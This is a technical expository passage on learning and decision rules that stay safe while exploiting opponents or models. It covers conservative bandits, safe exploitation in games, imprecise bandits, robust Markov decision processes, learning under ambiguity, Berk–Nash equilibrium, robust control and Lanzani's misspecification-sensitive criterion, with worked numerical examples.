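The theorem assumes payoffs with fixed averages and random noise, but its lower bound also applies when a hostile environment chooses the payoffs. Lattimore gives the example of a company that tries new strategies but wants especially low regret if its existing strategy is best. The company can't hold that regret to a constant without risking regret proportional to T if some other strategy is best. Conservative bandits avoid this trade-off because they are allowed to lose a fixed share of a baseline's payoff, so the permitted loss grows with T.

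### A safe strategy that tries every action

Müller and colleagues found that the obstacle disappears if the agent compares itself with a mixture that gives every action a positive probability. If the smallest of these probabilities is δ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm has an expected regret of at most 1 against this mixture and, ignoring logarithmic factors, of order √T/δ against the best fixed action.

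The condition matters because it determines whether the agent can learn without departing from its comparator. An agent that compares itself with Out has to depart from it, at its own risk, every time it wants to learn. If the comparator is a mixture that includes every action, the agent can try them all by copying the mixture, and it loses nothing relative to the comparator. Over T rounds, this gives the agent about δT trials of even the rarest action. These can reveal an advantage of about 1/√(δT), and the total loss from missing anything smaller is at most about √(T/δ).

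Müller and colleagues prove that for some comparators no rule can do better than this order. Their algorithm's guarantee is worse by a factor of about 1/√δ. If δ is as small as 1/T, the lower bound is of order T, in line with Lattimore's result for a single action.

Their algorithm adapts a method that Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues designed for full feedback in 2008. In each round, the agent follows the comparator with probability 1 − α and a learner similar to Exp3 with probability α. While α is at most 1/2, the agent plays every action with probability at least δ/2. No estimated payoff can then exceed 2/δ, and the learner's estimated regret within a phase is at most

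R = √(2T ln K)/δ.

The agent starts with α = 1/R, so it risks losing at most 1 to the comparator in the first phase. The phase ends when the estimates show some action ahead of the comparator by more than 2R. The learner is at most R behind that action, so it is at least R ahead of the comparator, and the agent's share of this lead is at least 1. The agent then doubles α and restarts the learner. It risks 2 in the second phase, after gaining at least 1, and 4 in the third, after gaining at least 3 in total. The same pattern holds in later phases, so the agent is never more than 1 behind the comparator by these estimates, which are correct on average.

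This is the running account again, but with an opening credit of 1. The credit matters greatly in matching pennies, where an agent that may risk nothing can never exploit anyone. With a fair coin as the comparator, δ is 1/2. Payoffs between −1 and 1 double the bounds, so over about three million rounds the agent's expected loss is at most 2, whatever the opponent does. Exp3's guarantee allows a loss of up to about 10,700.

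But the cautious agent is slower to profit from a weak opponent. Adding up the phases in the proof gives a regret of up to about 205,000 against the best fixed bet, compared with 10,700 for Exp3. If the opponent shows Heads 60 per cent of the time, always betting Heads earns about 605,000, while the cautious agent can expect to earn at least 400,000.

The result also shows that some max-min strategies are more useful than others. In Heads, Tails or Out, always staying out guarantees 0, and so does choosing each of the three actions with probability 1/3. Only the second strategy satisfies the condition, with δ = 1/3. An agent can use it without knowing which button is which. If the Tails button is missing, however, staying out is the only max-min strategy, and Lattimore's limit applies.

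When no max-min strategy uses every action, Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm on only the actions that one of those strategies uses. The loss remains bounded, but the agent competes only with the best strategy built from those actions. They did this in Kuhn poker, where it gives δ = 1/3. In runs of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm never lost money to a max-min player or to an ordinary low-regret learner, whereas the low-regret learner lost to both the max-min player and the new algorithm. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the max-min player won nothing. The new algorithm also played conservatively at first, but then exploited the bluffs almost as well as possible.

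The promise of large winnings assumes that the opponent's strategies don't depend on what the agent does, but the bound on losses holds without this assumption. An opponent that notices it is losing could switch to its own max-min strategy, and the agent would then earn nothing more.

### How far to trust a belief

In that algorithm, α rises only after the evidence has paid for the risk. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, consider an agent who has to decide how far to trust a belief without such a record. The belief θ describes the opponent's strategy, and the true strategy is θ*. If π(θ) is what the agent plays given its belief, the payoff gap for errors of size up to ε is

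Δ(ε; π) = max over θ, θ* with d(θ, θ*) ≤ ε of [max over φ of Payoff(φ, θ*) − Payoff(π(θ), θ*)],

where d measures the distance between belief and truth, and φ ranges over the agent's strategies. Li and colleagues call Δ(0; π) the missed opportunity, because it is what the agent forgoes even if its belief is correct. The risk is the largest gap for any error.

The agent plays the best reply to its belief with weight λ and the max-min strategy with weight 1 − λ. In matching pennies, its missed opportunity is 1 − λ and its risk is 1 + λ. For example, an agent with λ = 0.5 who believes that the opponent always shows Heads bets Heads with probability 0.75. If the belief is right, the agent earns 0.5 when it could have earned 1, so its missed opportunity is 0.5. If the opponent always shows Tails, the agent earns −0.5 when it could have earned 1, so its risk is 1.5.

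No strategy can improve on this trade-off. To earn λ against constant Heads, the agent must bet Heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, which earns −λ against constant Tails. Missed opportunity and risk therefore add up to at least 2. Risk here is the shortfall from the best reply, not from the max-min value, so even complete distrust has a risk of 1.

For other one-round games, let μ be the largest expected payoff in absolute terms, ν the max-min value, and η the greatest distance between two strategies that the opponent might use, which is at most 2. Li and colleagues show that the same mixture guarantees

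missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν) and risk ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν) + λμη.

The bound on risk isn't always tight. With 0.2 added to every payoff in matching pennies, the bound allows a risk of 2.4 at λ = 1, but the actual risk is still 2 because adding a constant doesn't change the differences between payoffs. The simulations agreed with the lower figure.

The bounds are much looser in games with states. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the max-min value is 0. The bound on missed opportunity is then 411(1 − λ)/(1 − 0.9λ). No strategy could miss more than 20 here, so the bound is informative only if λ is above 0.99.

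Li and colleagues also simulated a ranger protecting elephants from poachers, using the recorded movements of 32 elephants in and around Zimbabwe's Hwange National Park from 2009 to 2017. The ranger and the poacher each choose one of nine areas. If they choose the same one, the ranger gains the number of elephants there. Otherwise, the ranger loses the number in the poacher's area. Li and colleagues compared different values of λ against six types of poacher, and ran similar tests on games with two actions per player. In some of the two-action games, the results shifted gradually as λ rose from 0 to 1. In others there was no trade-off, because one action was best against every type of opponent.

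## 2007–2025: learning which set of possibilities to guard against

An agent can also use models that leave some things unspecified. Such a model might put the chance of Heads between 55 and 70 per cent and allow it to change within that range from toss to toss. The agent guards against all the possibilities the model allows, and only those. Appel and Kosoy defend this approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). They argue that any family of models containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, whereas a looser model can be true while omitting most of the detail.

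### One set of distributions for each action

In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a hypothesis M gives each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. In each round nature, meaning everything outside the agent's control, may pick any distribution in M(a). Its choice may depend on the history and on the agent's current action. The worst-case expected payoff of an action and the benchmark for the hypothesis are

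f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[u(a, y)] and v(M) = max over a of f(a).

Regret after T rounds is T·v(M) minus the lowest expected total payoff to which nature can hold the agent without leaving the sets.

This benchmark covers both safety and consistency. If M(a) contains every distribution, v(M) is the pure max-min value, and low regret amounts to safety. (If the "actions" are themselves mixtures and nature's choice can't depend on the draw, v(M) is the mixed max-min value.) If M(a) contains a single distribution, v(M) is the expected payoff of the best action, and low regret amounts to consistency when the model is right.

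Suppose the agent can only bet Heads or stay out:

| Probability of Heads | Worst case from betting | Worst case from staying out | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the probability of Heads is in fact 0.7 on every toss, all four hypotheses are true. An agent with low regret against each of them must average about 0.4, but an agent who considers only the first two can stay out forever and have no regret. As Appel and Kosoy point out, low regret against a whole class of hypotheses secures the highest benchmark of any true hypothesis in the class. Adding the range from 0 to 1 to a class therefore adds safety to the guarantee, provided the agent can still learn the larger class.

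People often choose as if they used such ranges. Kosoy gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black, but they value both bets less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because it would make the two bets on each urn worth $100 together. If the probability of red in the second urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on that urn is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first.

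### Discarding hypotheses that fit badly

In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) use urns to separate what an agent can learn from what it can't. Each urn holds five balls, black or white. A coin toss determines the colour of one ball, the "coin ball", for the whole game. Before every draw, a new administrator chooses the other four, which must include at least one of each colour. The agent can hope to learn the colour of the coin ball, but it can't use past administrators' choices to predict future ones. If the coin ball is black, the chance of drawing black is between 0.4 and 0.8 in every round. If it is white, the chance is between 0.2 and 0.6.

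A theory of the past consists of a prior belief about the fixed features and one permitted distribution for each past round. After every draw, the agent takes three steps:

1. It keeps only the theories that make the data at least α times as probable as the best theory does, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
2. It updates each remaining theory by Bayes' rule and combines the results with every distribution permitted in the next round.
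3. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff over these predictions, counting future payoffs too.

Because the agent repeats the test after every draw, a discarded theory can return.

In the simplest version, the two colours of the coin ball are separate hypotheses. The best theory with a black coin ball gives each black draw a probability of 0.8 and each white draw 0.6. These figures swap if the coin ball is white. Each black draw therefore multiplies the relative likelihood of "white" by 0.75, and each white draw divides it by 0.75. With α = 0.1, the agent rejects "white" once black draws outnumber white draws by nine. If 60 per cent of draws are black, this takes about 45 draws.

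The worst-case chance of drawing black then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. It never reaches 0.6, however long the agent watches, because the next administrator may include only one black ball. Epstein and Schneider prove a general version of this result. If the outcome frequencies settle and one value of the fixed feature explains them best, the agent's beliefs converge to that value, but the agent still guards against the whole set of possibilities associated with it. In the urn example, the theorem guarantees that beliefs converge to one colour unless the share of black draws tends to exactly one half.

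The theorem covers beliefs but not payoffs, which matters if nature can react. Suppose the coin ball is white, and the agent may pay 0.35 for a bet that returns 1 if the next ball is black. It accepts when its worst-case probability of black is 0.4 and declines when it is 0.2. Administrators who knew the history could include three black balls whenever the agent was about to decline and only one whenever it was about to accept. The number of black draws would then stay about nine ahead of the number of white draws, so the share of black draws would tend to one half. The agent would accept a quarter of the bets, lose an expected 0.15 on each, and average about −0.04 per bet offered, although declining every bet guarantees 0. Epstein and Schneider exclude this case by assuming that no administrator knows the earlier draws.

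They also apply the model to an investor who doesn't know the average return on stocks. After t months with an average log return of r̄, the investor considers every expected monthly return in the range

r̄ ± [λ + σ√(−2 ln α)/√t],

where σ is the monthly standard deviation, about 5.5 per cent in US data, and λ covers the influences that the investor can't learn. With α = 0.1, the second term is about 1.1 percentage points after ten years and 0.4 after the 79 years from 1926 to 2004, but λ never shrinks. An investor who guards against the worst return in this range buys more stocks as the evidence accumulates, even if the average return stays the same. The Bayesian investor whom Epstein and Schneider use for comparison holds the same share of stocks however many months lie behind the average.

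In their model, ambiguity about an unchanging urn vanishes. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* proposes a model in which such ambiguity can persist, to account for experiments in which people kept violating the standard theory of choice.

### Finding the hostile transitions

The agent's bets have no effect on the urns. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, the agent's action affects the chances of each next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows these chances only up to a set U(s, a) for each state s and action a. If an episode lasts H rounds, it can compute its max-min policy backwards from the end:

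V_h(s) = max over a of [u(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_{h+1}(s′)].

This is a Markov game in which nature sees the agent's action before it chooses p.

The max-min policy is needlessly cautious if most transitions are harmless. *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) considers an agent that knows the set U(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for each state-action pair, but not which pairs are adversarial. At an adversarial pair, nature may choose a different member of U(s, a) at each visit. The other pairs have fixed but unknown probabilities. The benchmark is the max-min policy of an agent that knows which pairs are adversarial and the probabilities of the rest.

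An agent that treats every transition as random can fall short of this benchmark forever. With the numbers from their experiment, a safe action earns 0.18 a round. Route A leads to a junction where nature sends the agent either to a good region worth 0.25 or to a second junction. Route B leads straight to the second junction, where nature sends the agent either to the good region or to a bad one worth 0.01. Suppose the agent spends n rounds on each route and always reaches the good region. It then takes Route A for another n rounds, and each time nature sends it through the second junction to the bad region.

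The agent has now seen as many good results as bad ones at the second junction, so it values that junction at 0.13. Half its trips on Route A went directly to the good region, so it values Route A at (0.25 + 0.13)/2 = 0.19. It still prefers Route A to the safe action, although Route A has earned only 0.01 per round since nature changed its behaviour. Over all 3n rounds it has averaged 0.17. The estimate is wrong because the agent assumed that the two transitions were independent, but the second junction turned bad only for an agent arriving from Route A.

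Their algorithm, OLRM, starts by treating every pair as random and adds a test:

1. It computes an optimistic policy. For pairs on its list of hostile pairs it assumes the worst member of U(s, a). For the others it uses the observed frequencies plus a bonus that shrinks with experience.
2. It follows this policy until it has doubled its visits to some pair or some pair fails the test.
3. It adds any pair that failed to the list and returns to step 1.

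With S states, A actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a pair fails after n visits if

Σ (predicted value of the next state − value of the state reached) > 5H√(nS ln(4SAHτ²/δ)),

where the sum runs over the n visits, τ is the number of rounds so far and δ the permitted probability of failure. The test is one-sided. A hostile pair that yields as much as predicted does no harm, so the agent can leave it off the list.

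With probability at least 1 − δ, regret after K episodes is of order SH^(3/2)√(AK), ignoring logarithms. This matches the bound for a comparable algorithm when every transition is random. But the test needs a lot of data. With ten states, two actions, ten rounds per episode and δ = 0.05, values range up to 10. After 10,000 visits to a pair in 100,000 rounds, the pair fails only if its average shortfall exceeds 9. After a million visits in ten million rounds, a shortfall of just over 1 is enough.

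Lim and colleagues also give a version for a game that never restarts, assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, whatever nature does. In their experiment with the two routes, this version earned more than the max-min policy, and the ordinary learning algorithm earned less. A robust policy that treated every pair as hostile did poorly.

Appel and Kosoy note that most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes has a different aim. The agent trains in a simulation at the centre of each set, then has to perform well in the worst environment nearby. It doesn't learn from an environment that already exploits the freedom the sets allow.

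### Learning the sets themselves

Kosoy's agent doesn't know the sets in advance. One of her examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a constant expected number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis fixes the expected total and leaves the split open. More generally, each hypothesis is a list of Z numbers, θ, that enters W linear equations. The set for an action contains every distribution whose expected outcome solves those equations.

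Her algorithm, IUCB, keeps a collection of plausible hypotheses, which at first includes all of them:

1. It selects the hypothesis with the highest benchmark and takes the max-min action for that hypothesis.
2. It repeats this action until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the collection substantially.
3. It discards the hypotheses that lie too far from any that fit the average outcome, and returns to step 1.

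Nature may use a different distribution in every round, but an average of distributions from a convex set still lies in the set. The agent therefore keeps the true hypothesis with high probability. While it does, optimism works as in R-max, and the agent either earns at least about the true benchmark or gathers evidence against the selected hypothesis.

The resulting regret is of order

(R/s) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T,

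ignoring logarithms and a term that barely grows with T. R depends on the scale of the equations. The number s is the sine of the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. When the angle is small, a slight error in θ can greatly change what nature is able to do. Fixing the probability of one event gives s = 1, and fixing the probabilities of k logically independent events gives s ≥ 1/k. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, so the agent may have infinitely many.

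Regret grows only logarithmically if misleading hypotheses are easy to refute. A hypothesis is misleading if its guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the true hypothesis's, but the best action under it is worse than the best action under the true one. Kosoy requires that, for this worse action, the expected outcomes allowed by the misleading hypothesis lie at least some fixed distance from those allowed by the true one.

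Kosoy shows that if the hypotheses are inequalities on expected outcomes in D dimensions, rather than equations, regret can be at least of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 1/3 for D = 4 but 0.98 for D = 101, where the average shortfall hardly falls as T grows. An inequality allows nature so many choices that an observed outcome may contradict few of the remaining hypotheses.

### What makes a class learnable

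Appel and Kosoy ask which classes of sets an agent can learn. They build on *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the decision-estimation coefficient for hypotheses with one distribution per action. If this coefficient is small, the agent can choose its actions so that every round brings either low regret or useful information.

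For sets, let m(a) be the agent's current estimate of the outcome distribution for action a, and let g(a) be the expected payoff under that estimate. One version of the coefficient is

min over p of max over M of {v(M) − E[g(a)] − γ E[D²(m(a), M(a))]},

where the agent draws a from the mixture p. D is the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution in M(a), and γ sets how much regret the agent will accept for information. If the estimate lies inside M(a), then D = 0, because nature could behave exactly as estimated without violating M. The agent can't refute M by taking that action, so it has to earn nearly v(M) from it.

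In each round, the algorithm forms an estimate and draws its action from a mixture that keeps a closely related quantity low. It then drops hypotheses whose accumulated squared distance from past estimates is too large. The estimates come from a simulated betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor with some starting wealth and the odds are the estimate. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth cannot grow. A bettor with a true hypothesis tends to profit whenever the odds lie outside its set, but its wealth can never exceed the total. With N hypotheses, the total squared distance from a true one is therefore at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, however long the game lasts. For 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is 9.9.

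But an estimate can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose an action's payoff is always 0.8, and a true hypothesis implies only that it is at least 0.7. An estimate of 0.9 doesn't conflict with the hypothesis, so the first group of bettors may never correct it. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when payoffs fall short of the estimates. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this keeps the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds to about 470, with 99 per cent probability.

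The main result concerns a variant of the coefficient that depends on ε, the typical size of the estimation error. If this variant shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the agent has an estimator whose total errors grow more slowly than T, the agent can keep regret below T raised to some power less than one. If the variant shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no rule can do this. The exact rates remain uncertain. For example, when the variant shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4), while the lower bound is only about √T.

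For Kosoy's linear problem, the new algorithm reduces the factor Z² to Z. In robust Markov decision processes with unknown sets, it achieves regret of order H√(S³AK) if the total payoff of an episode is suitably limited. Tian and colleagues' bound for unknown Markov games grows as K^(2/3), so the new bound is better in the long run. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. On the same payoff scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes lower than theirs only after about S⁷A episodes, or 20 million for ten states and two actions. The new algorithm is also too slow for large problems, whereas theirs is efficient.

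### Bad choices after good news

A max-min policy can perform needlessly badly when the environment is better than the worst case. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1 in the first round with unknown probability p. In the second round, action a gives a payoff of 1 and action b gives 0. Always choosing a yields 1 + p in expectation, which is 1 in the worst case, p = 0. A policy that chooses a without the bonus but b after receiving it yields exactly 1 for every p. Both are max-min policies, although the second gives up a certain payoff of 1 whenever the bonus arrives. This mistake doesn't lower the policy's worst-case payoff, because the bonus never arrives when p = 0.

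One remedy, subagent perfect minimax, resembles the refinements game theorists use to rule out foolish moves off the expected path of play. It first narrows the set of possibilities so that every history that could occur has at least a small positive probability. It then accepts only policies that are limits of max-min policies for these narrower sets as the minimum probabilities go to zero. If p is at least some ε > 0, always choosing a secures 1 + ε and is the only max-min policy, so the limit policy also always chooses a. A subagent perfect minimax policy exists whenever the sets of actions and observations are finite, and it is still a max-min policy for the original set of possibilities.

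Epstein and Schneider's agent avoids the mistake in another way, by recomputing the worst case after each history. Once the bonus has arrived, a yields 1 and b yields 0, whatever p was.

If a learner's only hypothesis allows every p from 0 to 1, it can also have low regret over repeated plays of this two-round game while choosing b after every bonus. Even if the bonus arrives every time, this learner earns 1 per game instead of 2. Adding the hypothesis that p is at least 0.9 raises the benchmark to 1.9 whenever that hypothesis is true, so a learner with low regret against both hypotheses must choose a after nearly every bonus.

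## 2016–2025: ε-safety and ε-consistency when all the agent's models may be wrong

An agent can use exact models and still suspect that none of them is true. Lanzani's examples are a central bank whose models of the economy all leave something out, and a firm that cannot list everything that influences its customers. The guarantees for sets of distributions do not cover this case, because they require at least one true hypothesis. Lanzani showed that such an agent can still be safe if it becomes more cautious when even its best model fits the data badly.

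### A good fit and a bad bet

The Bayesian who loses 0.2 a round at Heads, Tails or Out starts with equal weights on two possible probabilities of Heads, 0.9 and 0.4. The true probability is 0.6. Each Heads multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each Tails multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. After 12 Heads and 8 Tails, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of 0.4.

Relative entropy measures this drift. If Heads has probability p in truth and q according to a model, then

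R(p||q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Relative entropy is the model's average loss of log-likelihood per toss compared with the truth. Here R(0.6||0.4) = 0.081 and R(0.6||0.9) = 0.311, so the log-odds shift towards the 0.4 model by an average of 0.23 per toss. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under general conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the models with the lowest relative entropy.

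The 0.9 model is right about which side is more likely, but Tails comes up four times as often as it predicts, which greatly lowers the model's likelihood. The agent therefore settles on the 0.4 model and bets Tails. It never has a reason to choose Out, because one of the bets always looks at least as good. If it gives the 0.4 model a probability of w, it expects 0.8 − w from betting Heads and w − 0.8 from betting Tails.

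The same thing happens for every true probability between 0.5 and about 0.688, the point where the two models fit equally well. Just below 0.688, the agent loses 0.38 a round, and more data only make it more confident.

### When the agent's actions shape the data

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014; journal version 2016) gave a general theory of learners with wrong models. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, which puts probability one on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy. Betting Tails while believing in 0.4 is one such equilibrium.

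The agent's bets don't affect how the coin lands, but in most of their examples the player's own actions affect which model fits best. In one, an instructor praises or criticises a student after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so her comments have no effect. But she ignores regression to the mean and believes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of her comment, plus noise. Dishonest comments, such as criticism of an above-average performance, reduce her payoff by κ times the performance's distance from the average.

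Good performances tend to be followed by worse ones and bad performances by better ones, so praise seems to do harm and criticism seems to help. With κ = 2, the teacher in equilibrium criticises every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above the average, which is 81 per cent of them. She concludes that praise lowers the next performance by 1.43 and that criticism raises it by 0.33. As she reserves praise for better and better performances, the drop that follows grows, so her data support her mistaken belief. Her dishonest comments bring no benefit and lower her payoff by an average of 0.26 per student.

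Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The converse does not hold for players who always optimise exactly, so their behaviour may be unable to converge to some equilibria. The usual proof that Bayesian beliefs converge shows only that they do so with probability one under the agent's own prior. If that prior excludes the truth, the true probability of convergence may be less than one.

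### Robust control

The agents in that theory never doubt their models. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought such doubt into macroeconomics in 2001, drawing on control theory. Their decision-maker has one reference model q and imagines a hostile nature that can replace it with any other distribution p, at a cost that rises with the distance between them. An action a is worth

min over p of {E_p[u(a, y)] + R(p||q)/λ},

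where E_p is the expected payoff under p. The number λ is the agent's concern for misspecification. When λ is close to 0, changing the model costs nature so much that the value is simply the expected payoff under q. As λ grows, the value falls towards the worst payoff that q considers possible.

The minimum has a closed form, −(1/λ) ln E_q[exp(−λu(a, y))]. For a bet on Tails by an agent who is certain of the 0.4 model, it gives:

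| Concern λ | Heads probability that nature picks | Expected payoff | Cost to nature | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.66 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.18 | −0.82 |

The agent prefers Out once λ exceeds ln 1.5. At that level, nature's choice happens to be the true coin.

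Later work derived this criterion from axioms about choice and extended it. Tomasz Strzalecki did the first for a single reference model in 2011. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treated an agent with a whole set Q of models. They call these "structured" because each has a scientific or economic motivation. All other distributions are "unstructured" and serve only as a protective belt. In the main case, their agent values an action at

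min over p of {E_p[u(a, y)] + min over q in Q of R(p||q)/λ}.

(They write the formula with λ in place of 1/λ, so a high λ in their paper means little concern.) The formula amounts to computing the robust value under each structured model and taking the lowest. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues justify this step with two rankings. The first ranks an action above another only if its robust value is higher under every structured model, which leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks all pairs, using caution to decide those the first leaves unranked.

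If the concern shrinks to 0, the criterion becomes the older max-min rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), which guards against the worst model in Q but not against models outside it. In the coin game, the worst-case payoffs are −0.2 for Heads and −0.8 for Tails, so this agent stays out forever, even if 0.9 is exactly right and Heads would earn 0.8 a round. Both criteria belong to the family of variational preferences that Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini described in 2006, which allows any convex penalty on p in place of relative entropy.

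### Lanzani's criterion

Lanzani's agent also has several models, but averages over them instead of taking the worst. If μ(q) is the current probability of model q, and q_a is the distribution of outcomes that q predicts for action a, the value of a is

V(a) = Σ μ(q) · min over p of {E_p[u(a, y)] + R(p||q_a)/λ},

where the sum runs over the models. The agent updates μ by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest value in the current round. It therefore treats doubt about which model is best in the ordinary Bayesian way, and reserves its caution for the possibility that even the best one is wrong.

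No fixed λ makes this agent both safe and consistent. In the coin game, its beliefs settle on 0.4 whether the true probability is 0.4 or 0.6, and only the fit of the model distinguishes the two cases. With λ below ln 1.5, the agent bets Tails in both cases and loses 0.2 a round when the true probability is 0.6. With λ above ln 1.5, it stays out in both cases and forgoes 0.2 a round when the true probability is 0.4.

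Lanzani therefore makes λ depend on the fit. For a history of actions a₁, …, aₜ and outcomes y₁, …, yₜ, the log-likelihood ratio is

LLR = ln [max over p in N of Π p(yᵢ | aᵢ) / max over q in Q of Π q(yᵢ | aᵢ)],

where the products run over rounds 1 to t, and N is a larger set of distributions with no economic motivation. The ratio compares the best fit available in N with the best fit among the agent's own models. The concern after t rounds is

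λₜ = LLR/(ct), where c is a positive constant.

For the coin, N can contain every probability of Heads. If 60 of 100 tosses come up Heads, the best fit in N is 0.6, the best fit among the agent's models is 0.4, and LLR is 100 × R(0.6||0.4) = 8.1. With c = 0.1, λ is 0.81 and the agent stays out. With c = 0.4, λ is 0.2 and the agent bets Tails.

The average LLR is a better measure of how far the best model is from the truth than the total, which statisticians use to decide whether to reject a model. As data accumulate, the total grows without limit however small the error, while the average approaches the relative entropy between the truth and the best model. In other economic work, agents drop a model that fails a statistical test but then trust its replacement completely.

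With finitely many outcomes, N can include every distribution, so the agent needs no special knowledge to list a set containing the truth, even if all its models are wrong. With a continuum of outcomes, N has to be smaller, because a distribution concentrated on the observed data would always fit infinitely better than any smooth model. Lanzani shows in a longer version of the paper that even then N need not contain the truth. It only has to contain a distribution closer to the truth than any of the agent's models whenever none of those models is exact.

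### What the criterion implies about choices

The longer version also gives axioms for the criterion. The sure-thing principle is that if two bets pay the same when some event doesn't occur, the size of that payment shouldn't affect which bet the agent prefers. Under these axioms, Lanzani's agent obeys the principle when it bets on the composition of an urn, and when it bets on the colour of a ball after learning the composition. It may violate the principle when it bets on colour without knowing the composition, as most people do with Ellsberg's urns.

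A further axiom requires the agent to be equally concerned about misspecification whichever model it learns fits best, so all models share one λ. Lanzani argues that a separate λ for each model would count the same evidence twice, because Bayes' rule already lowers the weight of models that fit badly. His results also hold with separate λs, since the models that keep any weight in the long run all fit equally well.

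The main axiom for learning over time, Asymptotic Frequentism, requires nearly the same preferences after any two long histories with nearly the same outcome frequencies. A concern that kept alternating between two levels while the frequencies stayed the same would violate it. Together with conditions that stop the concern from falling to zero or growing without bound, the axiom implies that λ settles at a fixed multiple of the average LLR.

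### The two requirements

Write p*_a for the true distribution of outcomes under action a, E* for expected payoffs under the truth, and v for the pure max-min value. The rule for λ is ε-safe if every policy that follows the criterion almost surely averages at least v − ε in the long run, whatever the truth. It is ε-consistent under correct specification if there is some δ > 0 such that

min over q of max over a of R(p*_a||q_a) < δ

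implies

lim inf as t → ∞ of [u(a₁, y₁) + … + u(aₜ, yₜ)]/t ≥ max over a of E*[u(a, y)] − ε, with probability one.

The condition involving δ requires some model to be nearly right about every action. Without this allowance for small errors, consistency would not constrain an agent whose model puts the chance of Heads at 0.9 when it is really 0.901.

Lanzani used consistency as the second requirement in a January 2024 draft. The longer version, dated July 2025, proves consistency only for problems that meet two conditions. The same model must fit best whatever the agent does, and models with nearly the same predictions for one action must have nearly the same predictions for all actions. The coin game meets both conditions because the agent learns as much about Heads as about Tails from every toss. Bandit problems don't qualify, since the agent may learn nothing about the other actions from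 taking one.

An example from the longer version shows what goes wrong. Action 0 always pays 0. Action 1 costs 0.1 and then wins or loses 1. Its chance of winning is 90 per cent under one model and 10 per cent under the other, and the agent starts with equal weights on the two. The optimistic model is exactly right, so action 1 earns 0.7 on average. But the agent expects −0.1 from it, and any concern for misspecification lowers its value further. The agent therefore takes action 0, and because both models predicted the outcome, its weights stay the same and it keeps taking action 0.

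The agent is stuck because it cares only about the current round. Trying action 1 once lowers its expected payoff by 0.1, but the agent believes the trial has a 50 per cent chance of producing a win, after which action 1 would be worth an expected 0.54 a round. A Bayesian who gives each round more than about 0.27 times the weight of the one before would therefore try it at least once. The actual chance that this trial loses is 10 per cent, and if it does, an agent with little patience may give up on action 1 for good. Lanzani reports that under the likelihood-ratio rule the loss tends to 0 as the agent becomes perfectly patient.

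The published theorem covers all decision problems by weakening the payoff guarantee. An action a belongs to the set S_ε if its expected payoff is within ε of the best under some belief that the evidence from a does not contradict, meaning that the belief gives weight only to models with R(p*_a||q_a) ≤ ε. Let G_ε be the lowest true expected payoff of any action in S_ε. A rule is ε-self-confirming under correct specification if, whenever some model is within δ of the truth, the long-run average payoff is almost surely at least G_ε − ε.

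In the bandit example, action 0 belongs to S_ε, so G_ε is 0 and the stuck agent meets the weaker requirement. In the coin game with a true probability of 0.9, only betting Heads belongs to S_ε for small ε, so G_ε is 0.8 and the weaker requirement is the same as consistency.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the published paper has two parts:

1. For every decision problem and every ε > 0, there is a c > 0 such that the rule λₜ = LLR/(ct) is both ε-safe and ε-self-confirming under correct specification.
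2. For some decision problem and some ε > 0, no rule has both properties if λₜ always becomes negligible relative to LLR/t, or if LLR/t always becomes negligible relative to λₜ.

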